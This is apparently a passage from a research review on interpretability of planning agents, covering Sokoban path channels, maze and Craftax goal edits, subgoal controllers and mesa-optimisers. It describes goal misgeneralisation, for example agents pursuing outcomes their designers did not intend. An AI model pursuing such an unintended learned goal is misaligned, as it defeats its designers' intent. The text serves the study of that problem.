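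The agent can't push the box down and right at once, so it has to choose one route. The short-term channels for different directions inhibit one another at the same square, which lets a small initial advantage grow until one direction dominates. Suppose each direction's next value is 1.5 times its own value minus 0.5 times the other's, and box-down starts at 0.52 and box-right at 0.48. After one update they are at 0.54 and 0.46, and after four they are at 0.82 and 0.18. In the traced level, both routes were visible during the first move, and box-down suppressed box-right at the box's square during the second. The network's weights slightly favour down over right, which broke the tie. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero in a similar level, both routes stayed active.

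The agent has to stand above a box to push it down, so another set of kernels copies the box-down pattern into an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which then build a path to that position. The next-action channels pick out the planned direction at the agent's current square and spread it across the board, where the output layer reads it. After the move, the new image cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

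### Abandoning a path that hits a wall

Walls, targets and boxes add negative values to the path channels, which keeps paths from running through them. The extension kernels spread these negative values too, so an obstacle at one end of a path can weaken the path all the way back to an earlier choice.

Taufeeque and colleagues followed this process in a 20-by-20-square level. A path growing backwards from the target reached a square where it could continue straight or turn. It went straight because the kernels for straight extension have larger weights than those for turns. Further on, it turned and ran into a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back along the path until activity at the first choice weakened. The path then turned there instead and joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the wall positive, the network planned a route straight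 through the wall.

They repeated this intervention on transitions from 512 levels, using cases where a planned square lost more than half its activity in one step after a neighbouring square's activity had become negative. Making the neighbour's activity positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure may be because competition between directions also produces negative values in short-term channels.

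### Testing the channels, and comparing them with probes

If the path channels carry the plan from one move to the next, erasing their memory should lower the agent's solve rate. To test this, the researchers set channels' previous values to zero and recomputed their activity from a single observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To control for the number of channels, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

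The ablation tests what the channels remember and gives little evidence of how much they matter within a single move. The eight next-action channels are among the 37 whose ablation did little harm, probably because the network can recompute them immediately. But changing the channels that show the next move at the agent's own square redirected the agent in 98.9% of cases, and changing those that spread the move across the board redirected it in 99.7%.

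Taufeeque and colleagues used the same kind of intervention to compare path channels with the probes from the 2024 study. They measured how often changing the hidden state changed the agent's action.

| Planned movement changed | Success through channels | Success through probes |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent | 53.2% | 20.7% |

For boxes, the margins of error overlap (2.1 points for channels and 2.5 for probes), so the comparison does not establish that channels are better. The difference for agent movement is much too large to be explained by the margins of error. The channels' score for agent movement may even be too low, because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers included moments when it was pushing one.

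The probe scores are best cases. An intervention counts as a success if it works for any of the three alternative directions and does not immediately trap a box. Averaged over directions, the probes' success rates were only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent.

The researchers attribute the difference to how probes learn. A probe learns to predict future moves, so it can give weight to any channel that correlates with them, whether or not that channel affects what the agent does. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.6 to a channel that drives the agent's moves and 0.8 to one that only correlates with them. The smallest change that raises the probe's output by 1 adds 0.6 to the first channel and 0.8 to the second. More than half of the change then goes to a channel where it has no effect, so a probe that decodes a plan accurately can still be a poor tool for changing it.

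Probes can steer an agent better than this. Bush and colleagues used theirs to redirect the agent's path in up to 98.8% of levels, but they studied a different network in simple, purpose-built levels and intervened on several squares over many steps. The 2024 study used standard difficult levels and changed only the current square, so activity on the other squares still conflicted with the new plan.

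### A board sixteen times as large

The account of how paths grow also led to a way to extend the agent's abilities. Kernels work on a board of any size, but the network's output layer fits only boards of 10 by 10 squares. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues had replaced this layer with a small set of probes that matched the original layer on 77.9% of moves. With these probes, the network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both directions. It failed on long zigzag corridors on boards larger than 15 by 15, however many thinking steps it had.

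On a 40 by 40 board, activity in the path channels faded as a path grew, so the plan could not extend beyond about 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent weights by 1.2, which kept the paths active for longer. The network then solved a 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed, as well as zigzags of up to 25 by 25. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its detailed results show that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop while activity elsewhere became chaotic.

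The repair supports the explanation that plans fail on large boards because activity fades. It is less specific evidence for the extension kernels, because it strengthened all the kernels that update the hidden state. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels did not work as well.

### Other networks and unexplained behaviour

Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, according to how well each one predicted future moves. Each network had between 28 and 36 channels for box or agent movement, including both short-term and long-term ones. All four had extension kernels, and most showed the expected inhibition between directions. In the original network, this inhibition had appeared after 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The automatic labels matched the manual ones only moderately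 well, with an F1 score of 73.7%. The reported ablations come from the original network, so the comparison covers the networks' structure but not the effects of changing them.

Networks with other designs may plan differently. The 2024 study decoded future box movements from a network without recurrence, with an F1 score of 84.5%. That network computed its plan in a single pass, and the plan did not improve over later steps. Nobody has shown that it uses path channels or extension kernels.

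The explanation is incomplete even for the original network. It leaves 21 channels unlabelled and largely omits the separate memory cells in the recurrent layers, although replacing the cells' contents with averages lowered performance by 21%. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and returns to the first, and the researchers cannot explain how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

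### A value signal without the cost of a step

The 2024 study used probes to look for an estimate of each plan's value and found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by comparing whole plans. The later results suggest a simpler process in which directions compete at each square and the kernels spread the outcome along the paths, so the network can choose a route without assigning it a single score.

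The strength of activity in the path channels still works somewhat like a value. Targets add positive activity, obstacles add negative activity, and the network picks the direction with the stronger activity. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call this "sort of a value function" in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. If this value matched the training reward, it would favour short routes, because each step subtracts 0.1 points from the reward.

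To test this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the hidden state. One was 13 squares long and the other 7, and each stopped two squares short of the target. Pushing the box six squares further lowers the agent's score by at least 0.6 points, yet the network chose the longer route. When the longer route stopped three squares short and the shorter one still stopped two short, it chose the shorter one. Its choice depended on how close each route was to completion, and total length made no difference.

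On ordinary levels, both routes start growing at the same time and the shorter one usually connects first. The agent therefore tends to take short routes even though its path channels do not encode the cost of a step, and someone who watched only its normal play would probably conclude that it compares route lengths. The evidence against this comes from one specially prepared level, and long paths fade on large boards, which suggests that length can sometimes affect activity. The network also estimates future reward, and this estimate may include the cost of steps. Taufeeque and colleagues think the output layer probably computes it by counting the active squares in the path channels.

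## Looking for learned goals in agents

An agent can earn high reward in training while learning to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. If the learned and intended goals lead to the same behaviour in training, the difference appears only when the agent reaches a situation where they require different behaviour. The agent may then navigate and avoid obstacles as skilfully as before, but head for the wrong outcome. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. It is harder to notice than an ordinary failure in a new environment, where the agent gets stuck or moves erratically.

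In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that another group had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner led to much the same behaviour. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner.

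### How training history shapes preferences

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young tested how such preferences depend on training. Their agents earned 1 point for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Brown and Young trained one agent on each object, then retrained copies of each agent on eight of the objects, one copy per object, which gave 12 + 12 × 8 = 108 agents. They tested each agent in 276 new environments, each containing a different pair of objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

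These agents had never had to choose between two objects in training, but their choices were largely consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing A over B as 1/(1 + e^(score of B − score of A)). Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs.

Shape usually influenced the agent's choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training survived the second, even for features that the second goal did not have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

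Brown and Young explain these effects with a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of one weight for its colour and one for its shape. Training on a goal object raises its colour and shape weights equally until its value reaches a fixed level, say 2. An agent trained on red crosses then has a weight of 1 for red and 1 for cross. If it next trains on black crosses, black and cross gain only 0.5 each, because cross already contributes 1 of the required 2. The weights are now 1 for red, 0.5 for black and 1.5 for cross, so the agent prefers a red ring to a black one, even though its latest training rewarded a black object. If the training order were reversed, it would prefer the black ring.

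The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages better than the alternatives they tried. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the variation. They also trained another 190 agents in mazes that contained an additional, unrewarded object, and a model fitted without these agents predicted their preferences too.

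The weights in this model summarise behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the agents. They also used a single convolutional design and trained only one agent per training history. Still, the results show that knowing an agent's most recent reward is not enough to infer what it will pursue elsewhere.

### Telling a goal from a task or a plan

To find a goal inside an agent, researchers have to separate it from other information that also predicts what the agent will do.

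| | What determines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed task | An input that specifies the task | The rule input for MemoryAnti |
| Inferred task | Evidence the agent has gathered | Which of two levers pays more often |
| Plan | The situation and what the agent is pursuing | Push the box down twice, then right |
| Learned goal | Training | Getting boxes onto targets |

A probe that predicts where an agent will go could be relying on any of these, or just on the current observation. Decoding a goal also requires examples in which the goal varies. If an agent pursues the same outcome in every episode, a probe has nothing to distinguish, and the goal may exist only in the weights that turn observations into actions. Researchers therefore need an agent that pursues different outcomes in different situations, or several agents with different goals.

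Good evidence that a feature of the network represents a goal would meet three conditions:

1. The feature predicts what the agent will pursue better than the observation does.
2. It goes with the same goal across different layouts and situations.
3. Changing it makes the agent pursue a different outcome competently.

The last condition is the most informative, especially if the agent never pursued the new outcome in training. An edit that switches between two familiar behaviours might only activate one habit instead of another. If the agent can pursue an unfamiliar outcome just as competently, it probably has a general way of reaching outcomes and a separate representation of which one to reach.

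Researchers have applied parts of these tests to several kinds of agent, most of them not recurrent:

| Agent | Network | Recurrent | Training or instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | Convolutional | No | Reward for reaching cheese |
| Craftax agent | Transformer | No | Rewards for many achievements |
| Sokoban agent | Convolutional | Yes | Reward for pushing boxes onto targets |
| Subgoal model, grid world | Transformer | No | Predicting the actions of other agents |
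| Subgoal model, simulated robot | State-space model | Yes | Predicting the actions of other agents |
| Language-model agent | Transformer | No | Goal given in the prompt |

### Editing where the cheese is

The maze agent is useful for these tests because it pursues different outcomes in different mazes. Mini and colleagues studied its choices in about 5,000 mazes at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. Always predicting that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A regression that used three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the agent's choice even after they accounted for the number of steps, so the agent responds to both distances.

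Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, out of 128 about halfway through the network, whose activity marked the position of the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

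They then raised just one of the 32,768 activations at that stage of the network, in a single channel. The agent often walked to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation and ignored the real cheese. Places near the usual route to the top-right corner were easier to target than places far from it.

The researchers measured this control by removing the cheese and calculating the agent's average probability per step (a geometric mean) of taking the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, that probability was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.647 per step, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour about 1% of the time. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

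Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, but an agent trained to avoid cheese would also need to represent where the cheese is. The edit may make the network represent the cheese in the wrong place without changing its tendency to approach cheese. The cheese's position is also visible in the image, so decoding it from the channels reveals nothing new. Nor do the channels explain why the agent goes to the corner. The experiment shows that researchers can redirect competent behaviour by editing a feature they understand, which is an important part of the third test, but the feature is closer to a belief about a target than to a goal.

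### Changing goals through the weights

An experiment published in June 2025 looked for goals less closely tied to one visible object. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters that played Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It earned rewards for various achievements, many of which depend on others. For example, to make a pickaxe, it first needs a crafting table, which requires wood.

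The researcher trained linear probes on the agent's activity to predict its next achievement, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. These probes were accurate, but so were probes that read only the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious. Attempts to steer the agent towards other goals with the probes' vectors failed. Neither the probe comparison nor the steering test found a goal in the agent's activity.

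The researcher then looked for the goal in the weights by training copies of the agent for 50 million more steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows or only for making torches. This training penalised changes to the weights. The researcher then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

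Separate training runs with the same new reward changed many of the same weights. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, which need similar skills, also relied on overlapping sets of weights. When the researcher copied the weights for two rewards together, the agent mostly pursued both.

These grafts redirect competent behaviour, but each one had to be trained on its intended outcome. The penalty on weight changes also favoured small edits. Most of the new rewards were for things already useful in the game, so the grafts may have strengthened existing reflexes, such as gathering coal when it is nearby. The result suggests that a small set of weights can determine which of its skills an agent uses, but it does not show that the agent has a place where any chosen goal could be inserted.

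### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser?

The Sokoban agent has a plan many moves long that guides its behaviour, which the Craftax agent appears to lack. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal search. When researchers introduced the term in 2019, there were no known examples. They were concerned that such a system might search competently for ways to achieve a goal that differs from its training reward.

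Taufeeque and colleagues point to the process in the network that builds, compares and abandons paths, and to the strength of activity in the path channels, which they interpret as a learned value function. Because this value leaves out the small penalty for each step, they conclude that the agent's internal objective differs from its reward, though harmlessly.

The evidence that the agent plans is strong, since researchers have traced the planning to particular kernels and changed the agent's behaviour by changing its plans. Whether this planning counts as search depends on the definition. If a mesa-optimiser must score whole plans against an explicit objective, this network probably does not qualify, because its paths compete square by square and researchers have found no scores for whole plans.

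The evidence for a separate goal is weaker. The targets are visible on the board at every step, and fixed kernels start paths from them. A probe that finds the targets in the hidden state is therefore detecting the observation, as in the maze agent. The agent's tendency to push boxes onto targets, instead of away from them, is built into the weights. The interventions on its plans changed its next moves or routes, but did not give it a different outcome to plan for.

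The missing step penalty is also a minor difference, since the agent usually takes short routes anyway. The agent is therefore a good example of learned planning towards a fixed kind of outcome, but it is weaker evidence of how a network would represent a goal that could change.

In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on both Sokoban studies by this group, explained why planning should matter more in Sokoban than in the maze. An agent in a maze can often reach the cheese by moving up and right, and it can correct a wrong turn. In Sokoban, one bad push can make a level unsolvable, so training strongly favours agents that plan. He still expected trained networks to contain other mechanisms alongside their main goal, such as a simple bias towards moving right.

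Garriga-Alonso had also hoped to find planning in a network without having to interpret the rest of it. If a network planned by predicting several futures, scoring each one and choosing the one with the highest score, researchers could look for the step that makes the choice. The Sokoban agent does not appear to plan this way, so such a search could have missed its planning.

### Subgoals in models that predict behaviour

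A network can also represent another agent's goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The data contained observations and actions, but no rewards or labels for the agents' subgoals. One model worked in a grid world, and the other, a recurrent state-space model, had to control the joints of a simulated four-legged robot.

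In the grid-world model, linear probes could identify the expert's current subgoal from the model's activity. The probes became more confident as the model saw more of the expert's movements, which suggests that the model combined evidence over time instead of using only the current observation. The subgoal is therefore an inferred task, much like a belief about which lever gives a reward. Because the model can also produce actions, researchers can test whether its representation of the subgoal helps control them.

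Kobayashi and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained a small controller for each subgoal. At every step, the controller for subgoal g changes the activity e at one layer to

e + U_g e

where U_g is a matrix that belongs to that subgoal. For example, if e is (2, 1) and U_g has the rows (0, 0) and (0.5, 0), the controller adds (0, 1) and the result is (2, 2). If e were (4, 1), the same controller would add (0, 2). The change therefore depends on what the model is currently representing, which would not be the case if the researchers added a fixed vector.

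The researchers then switched on the controllers in a chosen order. Both models completed a large share of new tasks with longer sequences of subgoals, in orders absent from the training of both the models and the controllers. In the grid-world model, probes worked well from the middle layers to the last, but controllers worked best in the middle. A change in the last layers may come too late for the network to turn it into suitable actions.

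This is the strongest result on redirection among these studies, and it includes a recurrent network. It has the same limit as the Craftax grafts, because each controller had to learn its subgoal from labelled examples. Only the sequences of subgoals were new. It also resembles the multitask networks that learned a new task through a trained rule input while their other weights stayed fixed.

Kobayashi and colleagues later removed the need for labels by training a second network to generate the controllers and determine when to switch between them. In training, this network was given the whole sequence of behaviour, including later steps. It learned controllers that each led the model to a meaningful subgoal. When reinforcement learning chose among these controllers instead of individual actions, it solved tasks with rare rewards that standard methods failed to solve.

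### A language model with a goal in its prompt

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (February 2026) examined a much larger agent that receives its goal as text. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a written map of a grid, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

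The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and goal, made no significant difference, as expected if the model responds to the task and not to a particular arrangement. But objects that looked like goals distracted it. When a grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, in which case a tendency from training was competing with the instructed goal.

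Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's map of the grid. A small nonlinear network identified the contents of about 70% of squares, while a linear probe reached only 39.1% on 11-by-11 grids. On average, the decoded positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares from the true ones.

The researchers could then check whether the model's mistakes made sense given its own map, since an agent with a faulty map can make wrong moves while still trying to reach the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This figure should be compared with a baseline, because two of the four moves in an open grid often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a map with a randomly misplaced goal would make many wrong moves look right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded one,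 so the probe probably missed information that the model used.

The researchers could also decode some of the model's plans. A probe predicted the model's next move with 41.5% accuracy before the model had reasoned about the task and 66.5% afterward. The best probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

Editing the model's activity was less successful. The researchers took activity from versions of a grid in which the agent or the goal had moved and inserted it into the model. This changed the model's moves only when inserted at every layer at once, at the positions that represent the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the positions their probes had used had no effect. The model clearly holds information about its goal, but the researchers did not find a compact feature that controls which goal it pursues.

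### Retargeting the search

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes that researchers could change what an AI system pursues by editing its goal representation, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search. The proposal assumes that the system develops a general search process and an internal concept of something its designers want it to pursue, such as what the user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search.

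If retargeting a system's search worked, it would remove the risk that the system searches for ways to achieve an unintended goal. Designers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that researchers might have to reset the target repeatedly during training, before a search with the wrong target became capable.

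Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that a trained search would be general enough to work for different goals. An efficient search needs heuristics, quick estimates of which options are promising, and these may work for only one goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to the target is a useful heuristic wherever the target is, while a memorised table of distances to the top-right corner is faster to use but useless for any other target. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, much of whose knowledge is about which positions lead to a win. That knowledge would be of little help if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible.

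Wentworth replied that a system could learn heuristics that suit its environment and work for many goals, and that it could also create new heuristics by ignoring some constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance as a heuristic. He pointed out that people can use the same general abilities for very different jobs.

None of the agents described here meets both of Wentworth's assumptions. The Sokoban agent has the clearest search, but its kernels encode how boxes move and its paths start at boxes and targets. Writing a false target into the hidden state might send a box to another square, but a goal such as arranging the boxes in a row would probably need new kernels, because nothing in the known mechanism evaluates the boxes' positions relative to one another. This supports the commenters' view that a learned search can depend heavily on the goal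 it was trained for.

Researchers can only partly move the maze agent's target, and there is no evidence that the agent performs a general search. The controllers of Kobayashi and colleagues come closer to a usable set of controls, since researchers can select subgoals and combine them in new ways, though they cannot specify a subgoal that the model has not learned. These systems are small or narrowly trained, so they do not rule out a more general search in a larger one. Training on many goals favors such a search more than training only to push boxes.

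### What carries over to larger models

The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B has about 15,000 times as many. The Sokoban network's hidden state is laid out like the board, so researchers could inspect its channels as pictures, but they still could not label all of them. A language model has no such layout, and its tasks are much more varied. Garriga-Alonso hoped that understanding small planning agents would guide the study of larger ones. The small agents have provided hypotheses and methods, but the complete procedure does not scale to larger models.

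Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and instead worked directly on safety problems, using measurable tasks to check progress. The team recommends trying simple methods such as probing and steering first, and developing more complex ones only when those fail.

The AI company Anthropic has trained its language model Claude to translate its internal "thoughts", the company's term, into readable text. With an accurate translation, researchers could learn what a model is representing without tracing the weights behind it.

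Some evidence also suggests that large networks are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. *I Can See Everything* (2026) discusses an analysis by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who concludes that most neurons in large language models represent one central concept. In a preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", the units he counted, have one main job. The discussion calls this important progress but says it probably won't solve interpretability soon. Even if every neuron had a clear label, researchers would still need to know how neurons combine to make a model pursue one outcome over another.

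The controls used on small networks are easier to transfer than the full analyses. If a tool describes a language model's activity as "trying to finish the user's task", the description may only restate the prompt. Researchers can compare the tool with one that reads only the prompt, check whether its descriptions still predict behaviour when instructions and training conflict, and test whether editing the activity it describes changes behaviour. The Craftax probes were highly accurate but failed the first of these tests.
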